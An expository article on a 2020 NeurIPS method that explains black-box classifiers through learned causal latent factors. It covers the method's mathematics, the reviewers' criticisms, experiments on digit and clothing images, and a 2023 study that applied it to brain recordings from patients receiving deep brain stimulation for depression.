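# Matt O'Shaughnessy's research on generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers

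## The explanation problem and how the method works

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and gives a probability for each of several classes. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and people can learn very little from these numbers about why the network classified an application as "refuse". Researchers in explainable AI try to explain such decisions. Much of their work concerns post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a model after it has been trained, without altering it.

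In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) proposed a post-hoc method for explaining a classifier as a black box, without looking at its internal structure. The method learns a few hidden factors that together describe the data, and makes some of them strongly affect the classifier's output. A user can then change one factor at a time and see how the input and the prediction change. The trained model is called a generative causal explainer (GCE).

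Matthew O'Shaughnessy wrote the paper with Gregory Canal, Marissa Connor, and the professors Mark Davenport and Christopher Rozell, who advised O'Shaughnessy's doctorate. All five worked at Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. They presented the paper in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The method is the second of four aims in O'Shaughnessy's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Causality in Understanding Complex Systems* (2021). The other three are to collect data efficiently from systems that change over time, infer causal interactions in coupled dynamical systems, and model public and expert attitudes to AI.

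### What an explanation has to do

A global explanation covers the whole classifier, such as which aspects of an application matter to a lender's model across all applicants. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. Most post-hoc methods produce one or the other. The GCE belongs to a smaller group of methods that use a single model, learned once from many inputs, for both kinds of explanation.

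O'Shaughnessy and colleagues define explanation causally, so an aspect of the data helps to explain a classifier if changing that aspect, while everything else stays fixed, changes the output. Making this change is difficult because a classifier is a mathematical function that returns a probability for any numbers, including ones that no real case could contain. Their example is a loan applicant who is told that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had made a negative number of late payments. This may be true of the function, but it is useless because it describes the model's behaviour on inputs that no applicant will ever have, where no training data shaped that behaviour.

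The same problem arises with images. If someone blanks out a patch of a photograph to test whether it matters, the prediction may change because the content is missing or because the altered photograph looks unrealistic. So the method needs a way to change inputs while keeping them realistic, and a measure of how much each change affects the classifier.

### Latent factors, the generative map and the classifier

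The paper introduces the parts of the method with a toy example in which simple objects differ in colour and shape, and a classifier sorts images of them by colour. Suppose the objects are red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, all equally common.

A latent factor is one of a few learned numbers that together describe an input. A small image may have hundreds of pixel values, but in the toy case two numbers are enough to describe it, one for colour and one for shape. The method divides its latent factors into two groups. It trains the K causal factors, written α, to have a large effect on the classifier's output. The L non-causal factors, written β, help describe the data but are not trained to affect the output. In the toy case K and L are both 1, and after successful training α represents colour and β represents shape.

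A generative map g turns the factors into a data sample, X = g(α, β). The classifier f takes X and returns its class probabilities, and Y stands for the resulting class. Everything therefore runs in one direction:

(α, β) → X → Y

Suppose low values of α produce red objects and high values produce blue ones. If a user holds β fixed and raises α from −2 to 2, a red circle becomes a blue circle and the classifier's output changes. Changing β instead turns the circle into a square, but the output stays the same.

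To respect the data, g must produce realistic samples from typical values of the factors. The method treats each factor as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Feeding many random draws of α and β through g should produce a collection of images that looks like the real one, with the same objects in the same proportions.

The method learns colour and shape during training without being given either concept, and the classifier determines which one α represents. If the classifier sorted the same images by shape, the same procedure would put shape into α and colour into β. The method is therefore related to disentanglement, the effort to learn latent factors that each control a separate aspect of the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require less than most work on disentanglement does. They want to separate the aspects that matter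 to the classifier from those that don't, without requiring each individual factor to match a concept people have a name for.

### Measuring influence in bits

To train α towards a large effect, the method needs a number for the size of the effect. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | α)

H(Y) is the entropy of the class, the uncertainty about Y before one knows anything, and H(Y | α) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows α. In the toy case the two classes are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the colour leaves no uncertainty about the class, so I(colour; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Knowing the shape does not reduce the uncertainty, because half of the circles and half of the squares are red and the rest are blue, so I(shape; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

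Real classifiers fall in between. If the classifier gave red objects a 90 per cent probability of being "red" and blue objects a 10 per cent probability, knowing the colour would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. The maximum depends on the number of classes. It is 1 bit for two equally likely classes (about 0.69 nats, the unit the paper mostly uses) and 1.58 bits (1.1 nats) for three.

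To calculate the uncertainty for a given value of α, the method averages the classifier's probabilities over all the samples that g can produce with that α, whatever their β. If the classifier in the toy case instead put red circles and blue squares in one class, and blue circles and red squares in the other, colour alone would carry 0 bits about the class, as would shape alone, but together they would carry the full bit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore measure the influence of all the causal factors jointly, which captures influence that a combination of factors has but no single factor has alone. They concede that scoring each factor separately might make the link between factors and images easier to visualise.

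Mutual information ordinarily measures association. The paper argues for interpreting it causally by proving that, in the model above, where the factors are independent, it equals information flow, a measure by Ay and Polani that computes mutual information from interventions instead of observations.

### The objective

Training searches for the generative map g that maximises a sum of two terms:

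C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

C(α, Y) is the causal influence term and equals I(α; Y). D is the data fidelity term, which is higher when the distribution of generated samples, p(g(α, β)), resembles the distribution of the real data, p(X). λ sets the weight of fidelity relative to influence. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

Neither term would work alone. With C alone, g could learn to produce patterns that move the classifier from near certainty of one class to near certainty of the other but look nothing like the data, which is the loan applicant's problem again. With D alone, or with a very large λ, the result would be an ordinary generative model that produces convincing coloured shapes. Nothing would make α represent colour, and the two factors could just as easily represent shape and colour the other way round, or some mixture of them.

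The objective has no term that penalises β for affecting the classifier, so it discourages this only indirectly. If β could still flip the class after α was fixed, knowing α would leave uncertainty about Y, and C would fall short of its ceiling. In the toy case, once α accounts for the whole bit, β cannot affect the class. When C stays well below its ceiling, the objective does not ensure that β has no effect.

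### Training with a variational autoencoder

The objective does not specify what kind of function g is. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a linear map for their mathematical analysis and a variational autoencoder (VAE) for images. A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses inputs into latent factors and a decoder that rebuilds inputs from them. The decoder serves as g.

The encoder and decoder are both small neural networks. The encoder passes a 28 × 28-pixel greyscale image through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then a final layer that outputs a mean and a spread for each of the K + L factors. The decoder turns K + L numbers into a full image using three transposed convolutional layers. With six factors in total, the encoder has about 170,000 adjustable parameters and the decoder about 154,000.

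For D, they use the quantity that VAEs normally maximise, a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the data. This bound is higher when the decoder reconstructs each image closely, and a penalty lowers it when the encoder's factors stray from independent standard normal distributions. The penalty encourages the independence that the rest of the method relies on.

No formula gives C for a neural network, so the training program estimates it afresh at every step by sampling. In the main image experiments each estimate goes as follows. The program draws 100 values of α and, for each of them, 25 values of β. The decoder turns these into 2,500 images, and the classifier returns its probabilities for every one. Averaging over the 25 images that share a value of α gives the class probabilities for that α, written pᵢ(y) for the i-th draw. Averaging over all 2,500 gives the overall class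 probabilities, p̄(y). Then

C ≈ (1/100) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y) − Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y)

The first part is the negative of the uncertainty that remains when α is known, and the second is the total uncertainty. The estimate does not use the encoder because the factors are drawn directly from the normal distribution.

With so few draws, the estimate is slightly too high on average. Suppose α represented shape in the toy case, so that its true influence was zero. Twenty-five random colours seldom split evenly, so the averages for different values of α would differ by chance, giving a spurious influence of about 0.03 bits. Colour has an influence of one full bit, so an error of that size should rarely mislead the training. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 2,500 draws of α and 500 of β for more careful measurements on simple two-dimensional classifiers.

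To improve g, the program must also calculate how a small change in the decoder would affect C. Because the decoder affects C through the classifier, this calculation requires the classifier's gradients, which are the rates at which each class probability changes with each input value. The program uses them to work back from the probabilities to the generated image, and then to the decoder's parameters. The main experiments repeat this for 8,000 steps.

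Sampling takes up most of the training time. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt the method independently at the University of Amsterdam. On a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, training the GCE took about 34 minutes, against about 5 minutes for the same VAE without the causal term and a little over 1 minute for the classifier itself. Half an hour is manageable for a small problem, but each of the 2,500 extra images per step must pass through both the decoder and the classifier, so the computation grows with the size of both.

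### Choosing K, L and λ

Users of the method must choose how many factors of each kind to include and how heavily to weight fidelity. If this weight, λ, is too low, the generated samples drift away from real data. If it is too high, the fidelity term outweighs the causal term. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues provide a procedure for making these choices, Algorithm 1, which aims for as much causal influence as possible while keeping fidelity close to the best level the model can reach.

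The procedure starts with no causal factors and trains only for fidelity, adding non-causal factors until D stops improving. This sets the total number of factors. The procedure then converts one non-causal factor into a causal one and raises λ until D returns to near its earlier level. It repeats the conversion until C stops rising, adjusting λ each time because changing K and L shifts the balance between the terms. The user keeps the settings from just before C plateaued.

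Two factors would be enough for good images of the coloured shapes, and a third would not improve them, so the total is two. Converting the first factor brings C to 1 bit. Converting the second cannot raise C further, so the procedure gives K = 1 and L = 1. The authors chose K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05 for the handwritten 3s and 8s, and K = 2, L = 4 and the same λ for a classifier of three kinds of clothing.

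In practice the procedure requires more judgement than this suggests. Verhoeven and colleagues found no implementation of it in the published code and had to decide what it means for a value to "plateau" or to "approach" another. They defined a plateau as a point after which the trend reverses, and counted D as close enough to its target when it was within 5 per cent or closer than the next value tried would bring it. They started from λ = 0.001, multiplying by about 3.2 at each increase, and for the 3s and 8s ended with K = 1, L = 9 and the starting λ. The single causal factor matched the original, but λ was a fiftieth of the published value. They report that the explanations hardly differed. The explanations for this problem therefore seem to tolerate a wide range of settings, which is reassuring, but it remains unclear how well the procedure would work on a harder problem.

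### Reading an explanation

The method produces a trained encoder and decoder, and a person has to inspect their output. For a global explanation, the user encodes some real inputs, then moves one factor through a range of values in small steps while holding the others fixed. The decoder generates a sample at each step. The results are shown as rows of images, with the reconstructed original in the middle and a coloured outline around each image showing the class that the classifier predicts. In the digit example, changing α closes the loops of a 3 until it becomes an 8, and the outline changes colour. Changing one of the β factors may thicken or slant the stroke while the outline stays the same.

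O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use finer steps to examine the range where a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s switches its prediction. In that range, the left arm of a 4 bends over until it completes the loop of a 9, while the stem stays in place. Georgia Tech's summary for potential licensees, *Generative Causal Explanations for Black-Box Classifiers*, lists this kind of exploration among the method's advantages over a fixed picture that highlights important pixels.

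A local explanation starts with the encoder converting one input into values of α and β. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls the encoder a "local explainer", a name that reflects this use. Suppose a blue circle encodes to α = 1.3. This value has no meaning alone, but comparing it with the global sweep shows that the image is well inside the range where g generates blue images, which identifies colour as the reason for the prediction. Sweeping α from 1.3 then shows how much the image would have to change for the classifier to predict a different class.

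Any such reading has two limits. The sweep starts from the decoder's reconstruction of the input, so the explanation misses any detail that the classifier responds to but the reconstruction loses. The method also does not name α. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), one referee objected that the factor is impossible to name and too coarse for a user to explain a decision with. This matters little for digits, because anyone can see a loop closing. It matters more where the user does not already know which differences to look for, and the paper lists better ways of communicating a factor's meaning as future work.

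### What the method requires

The method requires the classifier's probability for each class and the gradients of those probabilities. Users can get both from any neural network they can run on their own computer, but not from a commercial service that returns only labels or probabilities. "Black box" therefore covers fewer situations here than the phrase might suggest.

The user also needs a dataset relevant to the task and a generative model large enough to represent it. The same referee saw the data requirement as a practical drawback, since the data behind a deployed classifier are often confidential and some rival methods need only the trained model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reply in the paper that any dataset will do, not just the original training set, but the explanation then describes which aspects of that dataset affect the classifier. For example, a hospital could use its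 own patients' scans to explain a diagnostic model it bought. It would learn what the model responds to in those patients, which may differ from what another hospital would find.

The method does not need labelled concepts. Nobody has to mark which images are red, which digits lean or which applicants have a steady income, or specify in advance how such features cause one another. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that users have to name the factors themselves at the end.

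## What the mathematics proves and in what sense the explanations are causal

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues justify their causal interpretation of mutual information with a short proof, Proposition 2. Proposition 3 shows that, in a case simple enough to solve exactly, maximising the objective finds the direction in the data that the classifier responds to.

### From intervention to mutual information

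A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In this one, arrows run from α and from β to the data sample X, and from X to the classifier's output Y. No arrow enters α or β. Because the aim is to explain the classifier, Y is the class it assigns, which may differ from the true class.

An intervention, written do(α), sets α to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into α. p(Y | do(α)) is the probability of class Y after someone sets α, and p(Y | α) is its probability among samples that happen to have that α. These can differ when something else affects both α and Y. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which two variables each copy the same fair coin toss. Seeing one reveals the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit, but setting one doesn't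 change the other.

The information flow between these two copies is 0 bits, because Ay and Polani compute it from the probabilities after an intervention:

I(α → Y) = ∫ p(α) Σ_y p(y | do(α)) log [p(y | do(α)) / q(y)] dα

Here q(y) is the average of p(y | do(α)) over all values of α. By Proposition 2, this quantity equals the ordinary mutual information I(α; Y) in the GCE's graph. To see why, compare setting α with observing it. Setting α does not change the distribution of β, so

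p(y | do(α)) = ∫ p(β) p(y | α, β) dβ

Observing α could also provide information about β, which gives

p(y | α) = ∫ p(β | α) p(y | α, β) dβ

The method draws α and β independently, so p(β | α) = p(β) and the two integrals are equal. Replacing do(α) with α throughout the formula for information flow then gives the formula for mutual information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive the same equality from the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for deciding when observed probabilities can replace interventional ones. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) uses the same simplification for the influence of independent noise.

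The proof depends entirely on the factors being independent. Suppose the two factors in the toy example were colour and shape, and that 90 per cent of the red objects were circles and 90 per cent of the blue ones were squares. Mutual information would then overstate shape's influence on a colour classifier's output by 0.53 bits, because shape would carry that much information about the output even though turning a circle into a square would never change it.

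### Why the measure is not a difference of averages

A more familiar measure is the average causal effect, the change in the average outcome when a cause switches from one value to another. It suits a trial in which patients either take a drug or don't. But Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues point out in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) that it captures only changes in the average and misses other changes in the distribution. Suppose α represents the size of a machine part, and a classifier accepts medium parts but rejects small and large ones. Switching from small to large doesn't change the probability of acceptance, so the average causal effect is zero, even though size completely determines the decision.

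O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject the average causal effect because a neural network's response to a factor may follow any pattern. They chose information flow over the measure that Janzing and colleagues propose because that measure scores individual arrows in the causal graph, and α affects Y only through X.

Information flow is harder to interpret than an average causal effect. An average causal effect of 0.2 means, for example, that a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, but an information flow of 0.2 bits has no similarly concrete meaning. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats information flow as a measure of total effect but concedes that it is difficult to express as the answer to a concise causal question.

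Information flow can also miss a factor's influence on the class. In the earlier toy case where the class depended on the combination of colour and shape, each factor alone has an information flow of 0 bits, even though changing either one always changes the class. Scoring the causal factors jointly solves this problem only when the factors that combine are all in α. If colour were α and shape were β, the information flow from α in the GCE's objective would still be 0 bits.

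For independent causes like these, the measure that Janzing and colleagues prefer equals I(α; Y | β), the information α provides once β is known, which is 1 bit in this case. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered this alternative and proved how it differs from theirs:

I(α; Y | β) = I(α; Y) + I(α; β | Y)

The last term measures how closely α and β are related given the class. The paper illustrates it with an auction where paintings sell for their beauty or their historical value. A sold painting without historical value is likely to be beautiful, even if the two qualities are unrelated among paintings in general. The authors saw no strong reason to encourage this pattern, because learned factors may not correspond to meaningful qualities. Both measures have a causal interpretation, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds.

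### A linear classifier

Proposition 3 covers the whole objective, including data fidelity. Each data point has N coordinates, which are independent standard normal variables, so the distribution is the same in every direction. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, aᵀx, and gives class 1 the probability σ(aᵀx), where σ is the normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes.

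The generative map is also linear:

X = w_α α + W_β β + ε

Raising α by 1 moves the point by w_α. The columns of W_β are the corresponding directions for the N − 1 non-causal factors, and ε is noise with variance γ in each coordinate. All the directions have the same fixed length, √(1 − γ), so training determines only their orientation.

For a given α, the generated points form a smaller cloud centred on w_α α. Averaging the classifier's probability over that cloud gives

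p(Y = 1 | α) = σ( α aᵀw_α / √(1 + |W_βᵀa|² + γ|a|²) )

The numerator is the distance that α moves the cloud across the boundary, scaled by the classifier's steepness. The denominator grows when β or the noise spreads the cloud across the boundary.

The table uses a two-dimensional example with a = (3, 0), negligible noise, and perpendicular directions of length 1. It shows the effect of turning the causal direction away from a.

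| Angle between w_α and a | Probability of class 1 at α = 1 | Information from α | Further information from β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | σ(3 / √1) = 0.999 | 0.67 bits | 0 bits |
| 45° | σ(2.12 / √5.5) = 0.82 | 0.24 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 90° | σ(0) = 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.67 bits |

The two factors together always provide 0.67 bits, because they determine the point. The remaining 0.33 bits are the classifier's uncertainty about points near its boundary. Turning w_α towards a moves information from β to α.

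The same reasoning gives the general proof. α has the most influence when w_α is parallel to a and every β direction is perpendicular to a. Fidelity is highest when all the directions are perpendicular to one another, because the generated cloud is then as round as the real one. One arrangement satisfies both conditions, so Proposition 3 holds for any λ above zero.

This agreement depends on the features being uncorrelated. Suppose the first coordinate is a loan applicant's income and the second is years of education, in standardised units with a correlation of 0.8. The lender's classifier has a = (3, 0), so it ignores education. A linear map that reproduces these data and gives α as much influence as possible has w_α = (1, 0.8) and w_β = (0, 0.6). As intended, β has no effect on the classifier's output. Changing α does affect the output, but only through income. A user who varies α sees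 education rise along with income, and may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses both.

### The "and" classifier and the role of λ

With other classifiers, influence and fidelity can conflict. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show this with an "and" classifier, which assigns class 1 when both coordinates of a point are positive. They explain this classifier with two causal factors and no non-causal ones.

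Assume a sharp boundary and very little noise. If both factor directions point diagonally, towards the region where both coordinates are positive, all the generated points lie close to one diagonal line. Half of them belong to class 1 and α determines which, so the causal influence is close to its maximum of 1 bit. If the directions are at right angles, the generated points form a round cloud, like the data. Only a quarter of them belong to class 1, which lowers the uncertainty about the class, and therefore the influence, to 0.81 bits.

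When λ is small, the objective favours the diagonal arrangement, so the explanation leaves out points with one positive and one negative coordinate. These points make up half of the real data, and a user needs them to discover that the classifier requires both conditions. As λ increases, the best directions move apart and the explanation includes these points again, which is why Algorithm 1 raises λ until fidelity recovers.

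Once the two directions are exactly at right angles, rotating them together changes neither term of the objective, because the cloud is round and the objective evaluates the two causal factors jointly. The objective therefore determines what the pair represents, but not what each factor represents on its own.

### The dispute over the word "causal"

All four NeurIPS reviewers of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper questioned, in some form, how much causality contributes to the method. Nothing in the causal graph causes α or β, so intervening on them deletes no arrows, and one reviewer concluded that this makes almost all the techniques of causal inference trivial. Another objected that mutual information measures association, and that no measure of association can measure causation. If both points are right, the method only finds hidden factors that are informative about the class, much as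 the generative model InfoGAN finds factors informative about its own images. One reviewer suggested calling the factors "informative", because "causal" might lead readers to expect causal connections among the features.

The point about the graph is correct. O'Shaughnessy and his coauthors agreed in their reply that the proof is very simple, but argued that it works only because of their modelling choices. They made α and β independent, and without that independence, mutual information might not measure causal influence.

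The point about association is correct in general, and Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, also warns that mutual information need not reflect causal flows, but "never" is too strong. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned the drug at random, so an association between the drug and recovery measures the drug's effect. Janzing and colleagues likewise accept mutual information as a measure of a cause's strength when the cause's influence is the only source of the association.

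Training a GCE is an experiment of this kind because the program draws α at random instead of searching a dataset for images that happen to have a particular α. This sets α by intervention, so the causal claim is true of the generated images.

The claim is also modest, since any generative model with independent factors would support it. Those factors would affect the classifier's output too. The GCE differs by concentrating that influence in α.

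The claim also concerns causes of the classifier's output, which can differ from causes in the world. A disease changes how a scan looks, and the scan determines the classifier's diagnosis. Suppose portable scanners leave a mark in the corner of the image, and hospitals use them mostly for very ill patients. A classifier might rely on the mark, and an explanation that identified it would be correct, since removing the mark would change the diagnosis, though not the patient's health. Such an explanation can expose a fault in the classifier, but it should not be used to guide treatment.

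After O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replied to the reviews, two referees raised their scores, one from 5 to 6 and the other from 6 to 7. The meta-reviewer, who summarised the reviews and recommended a decision, called the paper borderline and leaned towards accepting it, but urged the authors to revise the storyline and discuss disentanglement research. The meta-reviewer also still felt that causality was "not really needed". That seems fair, because Proposition 2 justifies the word "causal" but the objective and the training would be the same without it.

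### How much influence β can keep

One referee made a more practical objection. Proposition 3 shows that β has no effect on a linear classifier with Gaussian data, but realistic data are not Gaussian, so in general nothing guarantees this result. The referee is right that there is no guarantee of zero influence, but a high score for α leaves little for β to add, because the information from both is the sum of two parts:

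I(α, β; Y) = I(α; Y) + I(β; Y | α) ≤ log M

With M classes, the uncertainty about the class is at most log M. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report I(α; Y) = 1.03 nats for a classifier of three kinds of clothing, where the maximum is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Once α is known, β can therefore add at most about 0.07 nats (0.10 bits) of information about the class.

This limit is an average, so β could still have a large effect on some of the generated images. For example, it could determine which of two equally likely classes the classifier assigns to about a tenth of the images and have no effect on the rest.

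The same 1.03 nats limits how often a guess of the class from α alone would be wrong. The authors use an inequality by Feder and Merhav. For small errors, it means that an error rate of e requires at least 2e bits of remaining uncertainty. The 2 comes from the case of a coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty and is guessed wrong half the time. In bits, the maximum is 1.585 and α provides 1.486, leaving at most 0.099. The error rate is therefore at most half of that, just under 5 per cent.

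O'Shaughnessy and colleagues interpret this to mean that α explains at least 95 per cent of the classifier's behaviour. They propose using a high I(α; Y) as a certificate that the generative model is large enough for the task.

Both limits apply to images that the decoder generates from random values of α and β, but not automatically to real inputs. Neither α nor β captures details that the decoder loses, such as the weave of a fabric, so the limits don't account for them. A decoder that produced only one stereotyped t-shirt, one dress and one coat could reach the full 1.10 nats, with no error in predicting the class from α, yet explain very little about how the classifier treats real clothes. A high I(α; Y) is therefore informative about real inputs only if data fidelity is also high.

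## Tests on image classifiers and on brain recordings

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the GCE on classifiers of small greyscale images, where it is easy to see what a factor changes. In 2023, a clinical team that included four of the paper's five authors applied the method to brain recordings, where nobody knew beforehand which differences the classifier was using.

### Handwritten digits

The digit images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained a classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to tell 3s from 8s, and it labelled 99.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Their GCE had one causal factor, α, and seven non-causal factors, β. Changing α turned a 3 into an 8 and switched the predicted class, while changing the β factors altered only details such as slant and thickness.

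A classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s, also 99.6 per cent accurate, gave a similar result with two causal factors, two non-causal factors and λ = 0.1. Both causal factors changed the prediction, and the non-causal ones changed only style, such as rotation and thickness.

This evidence consists of sample images that readers judge by eye. The classifier's accuracy also weakens the evidence. The classifier is right 99.6 per cent of the time, so it separates 3s from 8s in nearly the same way as the true labels do. A generative model trained on those labels, with no access to the classifier, might therefore produce much the same pictures. A more demanding test would use a classifier that relies on the wrong feature. For example, a classifier trained on upright 3s and slanted 8s might learn to use slant, and α should then represent slant instead of the loops. The paper's image experiments include no classifier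 of this kind.

### Three kinds of clothing

The second set of tests used Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. A classifier of the same design as before sorted t-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 per cent accuracy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered this a harder task because the garments look alike. They used two causal and four non-causal factors and tested the result numerically in two ways.

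They first calculated the information flow from each factor to the classifier's output, which was large for the causal factors and small for the non-causal ones. Training maximises the joint information flow from α, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked.

The other test used real images that the GCE had not trained on. The encoder converted each image into six factors, the researchers replaced one factor with a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilt the image for the classifier to label. Randomising a causal factor reduced accuracy substantially, while randomising a non-causal one barely changed it. The researchers also measured accuracy on images that the VAE rebuilt with all six factors unchanged, to separate the effect of losing a factor from the effect of imperfect reconstruction. This test is better evidence than the information flow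 because it uses real garments and their true labels. The altered images also still look like clothes, unlike the images with masked pixels that researchers often use in such tests.

A NeurIPS reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper noticed that the two tests rank the causal factors differently. α₂ has the higher information flow, but randomising α₁ reduces accuracy more. The paper does not explain this surprising difference. If α₂ alone provides a lot of information about the class, an image that keeps its α₂ should usually keep its class even when α₁ changes.

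One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the tests use different factor values. The information flow calculation draws every factor from a normal distribution, while the accuracy test keeps five of the six factors at values encoded from real garments, which may follow a different distribution. Both tests still separate α from β, so the discrepancy matters mainly to a user who wants to know which causal factor is more important.

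### How large the generative model must be

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also explained the clothing classifier with VAEs of five sizes, from 8 to 64 filters (detectors of local patterns) in each convolutional layer. The smallest VAE had about 12,000 adjustable parameters and the largest about 324,000. They trained the VAEs with different values of λ and recorded the average causal influence and data fidelity over the last 50 training steps.

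The small models could not satisfactorily separate the factors and produce realistic images at the same time. With λ at about 0.013, changing α₁ in the 8-filter model still changed the predicted class and changing β₁ did not, but the images only weakly resembled real garments. The 64-filter model separated the factors and produced realistic clothes. A user who checked only whether α affects the class and β does not could therefore accept a model that is too small.

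The explainer can be smaller than the classifier, at least when the images are simple. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the clothing classifier has about 1.2 million parameters, and the largest VAE is about a quarter of that size. One reviewer had worried that the explainer might need about as much capacity as the classifier.

### Doubts about larger problems

The same reviewer's main concern was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Photographs are much harder to model than small pictures of shirts, and the user of a black-box classifier may not know how large a generative model to use. Image generators have improved greatly since 2020, so realistic samples are easier to obtain, but generating and classifying thousands of photographs at every training step would still take a lot of computation.

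The computation required grows with the number of classes. The main experiments estimate causal influence from 100 draws of α, which limits the estimate to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With 1,000 classes the true influence could be as high as about 10 bits, so measuring it would take many more draws.

Another reviewer asked what would happen if a classifier relied on many factors instead of one to three. The explanation would be harder to read. The objective scores the causal factors jointly, so the effect of one may depend on the values of the others, and varying them one at a time can miss this. With five values per factor, a user can look at all 25 combinations of two factors, but ten factors would give almost 10 million.

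A more favourable reviewer thought the paper's illustrative examples made up for its lack of large-scale experiments. The examples make the method easy to understand and check, but they don't measure how well it works on complex data.

### Brain recordings during treatment for depression

Deep brain stimulation delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) followed ten patients with treatment-resistant depression through 24 weeks of stimulation to the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. O'Shaughnessy, Canal, Connor and Rozell are among the study's 25 authors.

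Nine patients responded to treatment, meaning their scores on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a clinician's rating of symptoms, fell by more than half. Seven reached remission, a score below 8. The trial had no comparison group, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the stimulation.

The researchers wanted a measure of recovery that did not depend on interviews. A patient's interview score can rise because of a stressful week or poor sleep, and the psychiatrist then has to decide whether to increase the voltage or wait. The implanted device could also record local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of nearby brain cells. Six patients had usable recordings. The team used data from the five who followed a typical course of recovery for training, and kept data from the sixth, P001, who relapsed, for a separate test.

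Each week the team recorded about seven and a half minutes of activity with the stimulation switched off, and divided it into 10-second segments. They described each segment with 20 features:

- the strength of the signal in six frequency bands in each hemisphere (12 features)
- coherence, or how closely two signals vary together, in the same six bands (6 features)
- the coupling between slow and fast rhythms in each hemisphere (2 features)

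The researchers then trained a neural network to distinguish the first four weeks, labelled "sick", from the last four, labelled "stable response". They trained it on four patients and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each patient had been tested. The average area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.87 ± 0.09. This is the probability that the classifier rates a random "sick" segment as more likely to be sick than a random "stable response" segment, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although each patient contributed many segments, the result shows only that the pattern carried over among five people.

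### Reducing the classifier to one number

The team trained a GCE with a single causal factor, called the spectral discriminative component (SDC). High SDC values correspond to the "sick" state and low values to "stable response". The non-causal factors describe the remaining variation in the recordings.

To interpret the SDC, the researchers varied it and used the decoder to see how the 20 features changed together. Moving the SDC from "sick" to "stable response" increased the signal's strength in several bands between 8 and 40 Hz, especially the beta band (13–30 Hz) on both sides of the brain. A separate method, which shuffles groups of related features and measures how much the classifier's performance drops, identified a similar set of features.

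This application avoids part of the naming problem that arises with images, because each feature already has a name. The classifier already gives a single number, the probability of "sick", but the GCE adds a decoder that converts the SDC back into a pattern of brain activity that researchers can compare with earlier findings.

Earlier studies had found that brief stimulation during surgery reduces beta activity. Alagapan and colleagues found the same reduction in the left low beta band (13–20 Hz) during the first month, but by the last month activity had unexpectedly risen above its level before treatment. The change went in the same direction in all five patients. The reported p-value of 0.031 is the smallest the one-sided test can give with five patients, so even this consistent result provides limited statistical evidence.

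The researchers checked the GCE in several ways. More information flowed to the classifier's output from the SDC than from the other components. They also repeated the randomisation test from the clothing experiment, training the GCE on four patients and applying it to the fifth. Randomising the SDC made the classifier perform worse, but randomising the other components did not. When they gave reconstructed recordings to a classifier trained on the originals, the AUROC was 0.89 ± 0.03, so the reconstruction kept most of what the classifier needed. These checks used patients whose data the GCE had not seen and are good evidence that it explained this classifier, but they do not establish that the classifier had learned to recognise depression.

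### Tracking recovery from week to week

The team had trained the classifier and the GCE only on data from the first and last months. They then calculated the SDC for weeks 5 to 20 and compared the patients' weekly state based on the SDC with their state based on the symptom scale. The area under the curve was 0.94 ± 0.036.

This agreement is easier to reach than it sounds. The study counts a patient as "sick" until a lasting improvement begins and as in "stable response" from then on, so a typical patient's state changes only once. Two measures that both improve over six months will agree in most weeks if they cross their thresholds at about the same time.

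The timing of the recordings is another problem, because every "sick" recording used for training came from the beginning of treatment and every "stable response" recording from the end. Healing around the electrodes, changes in the device or months of stimulation might therefore help the classifier separate the two groups, even if these had nothing to do with mood.

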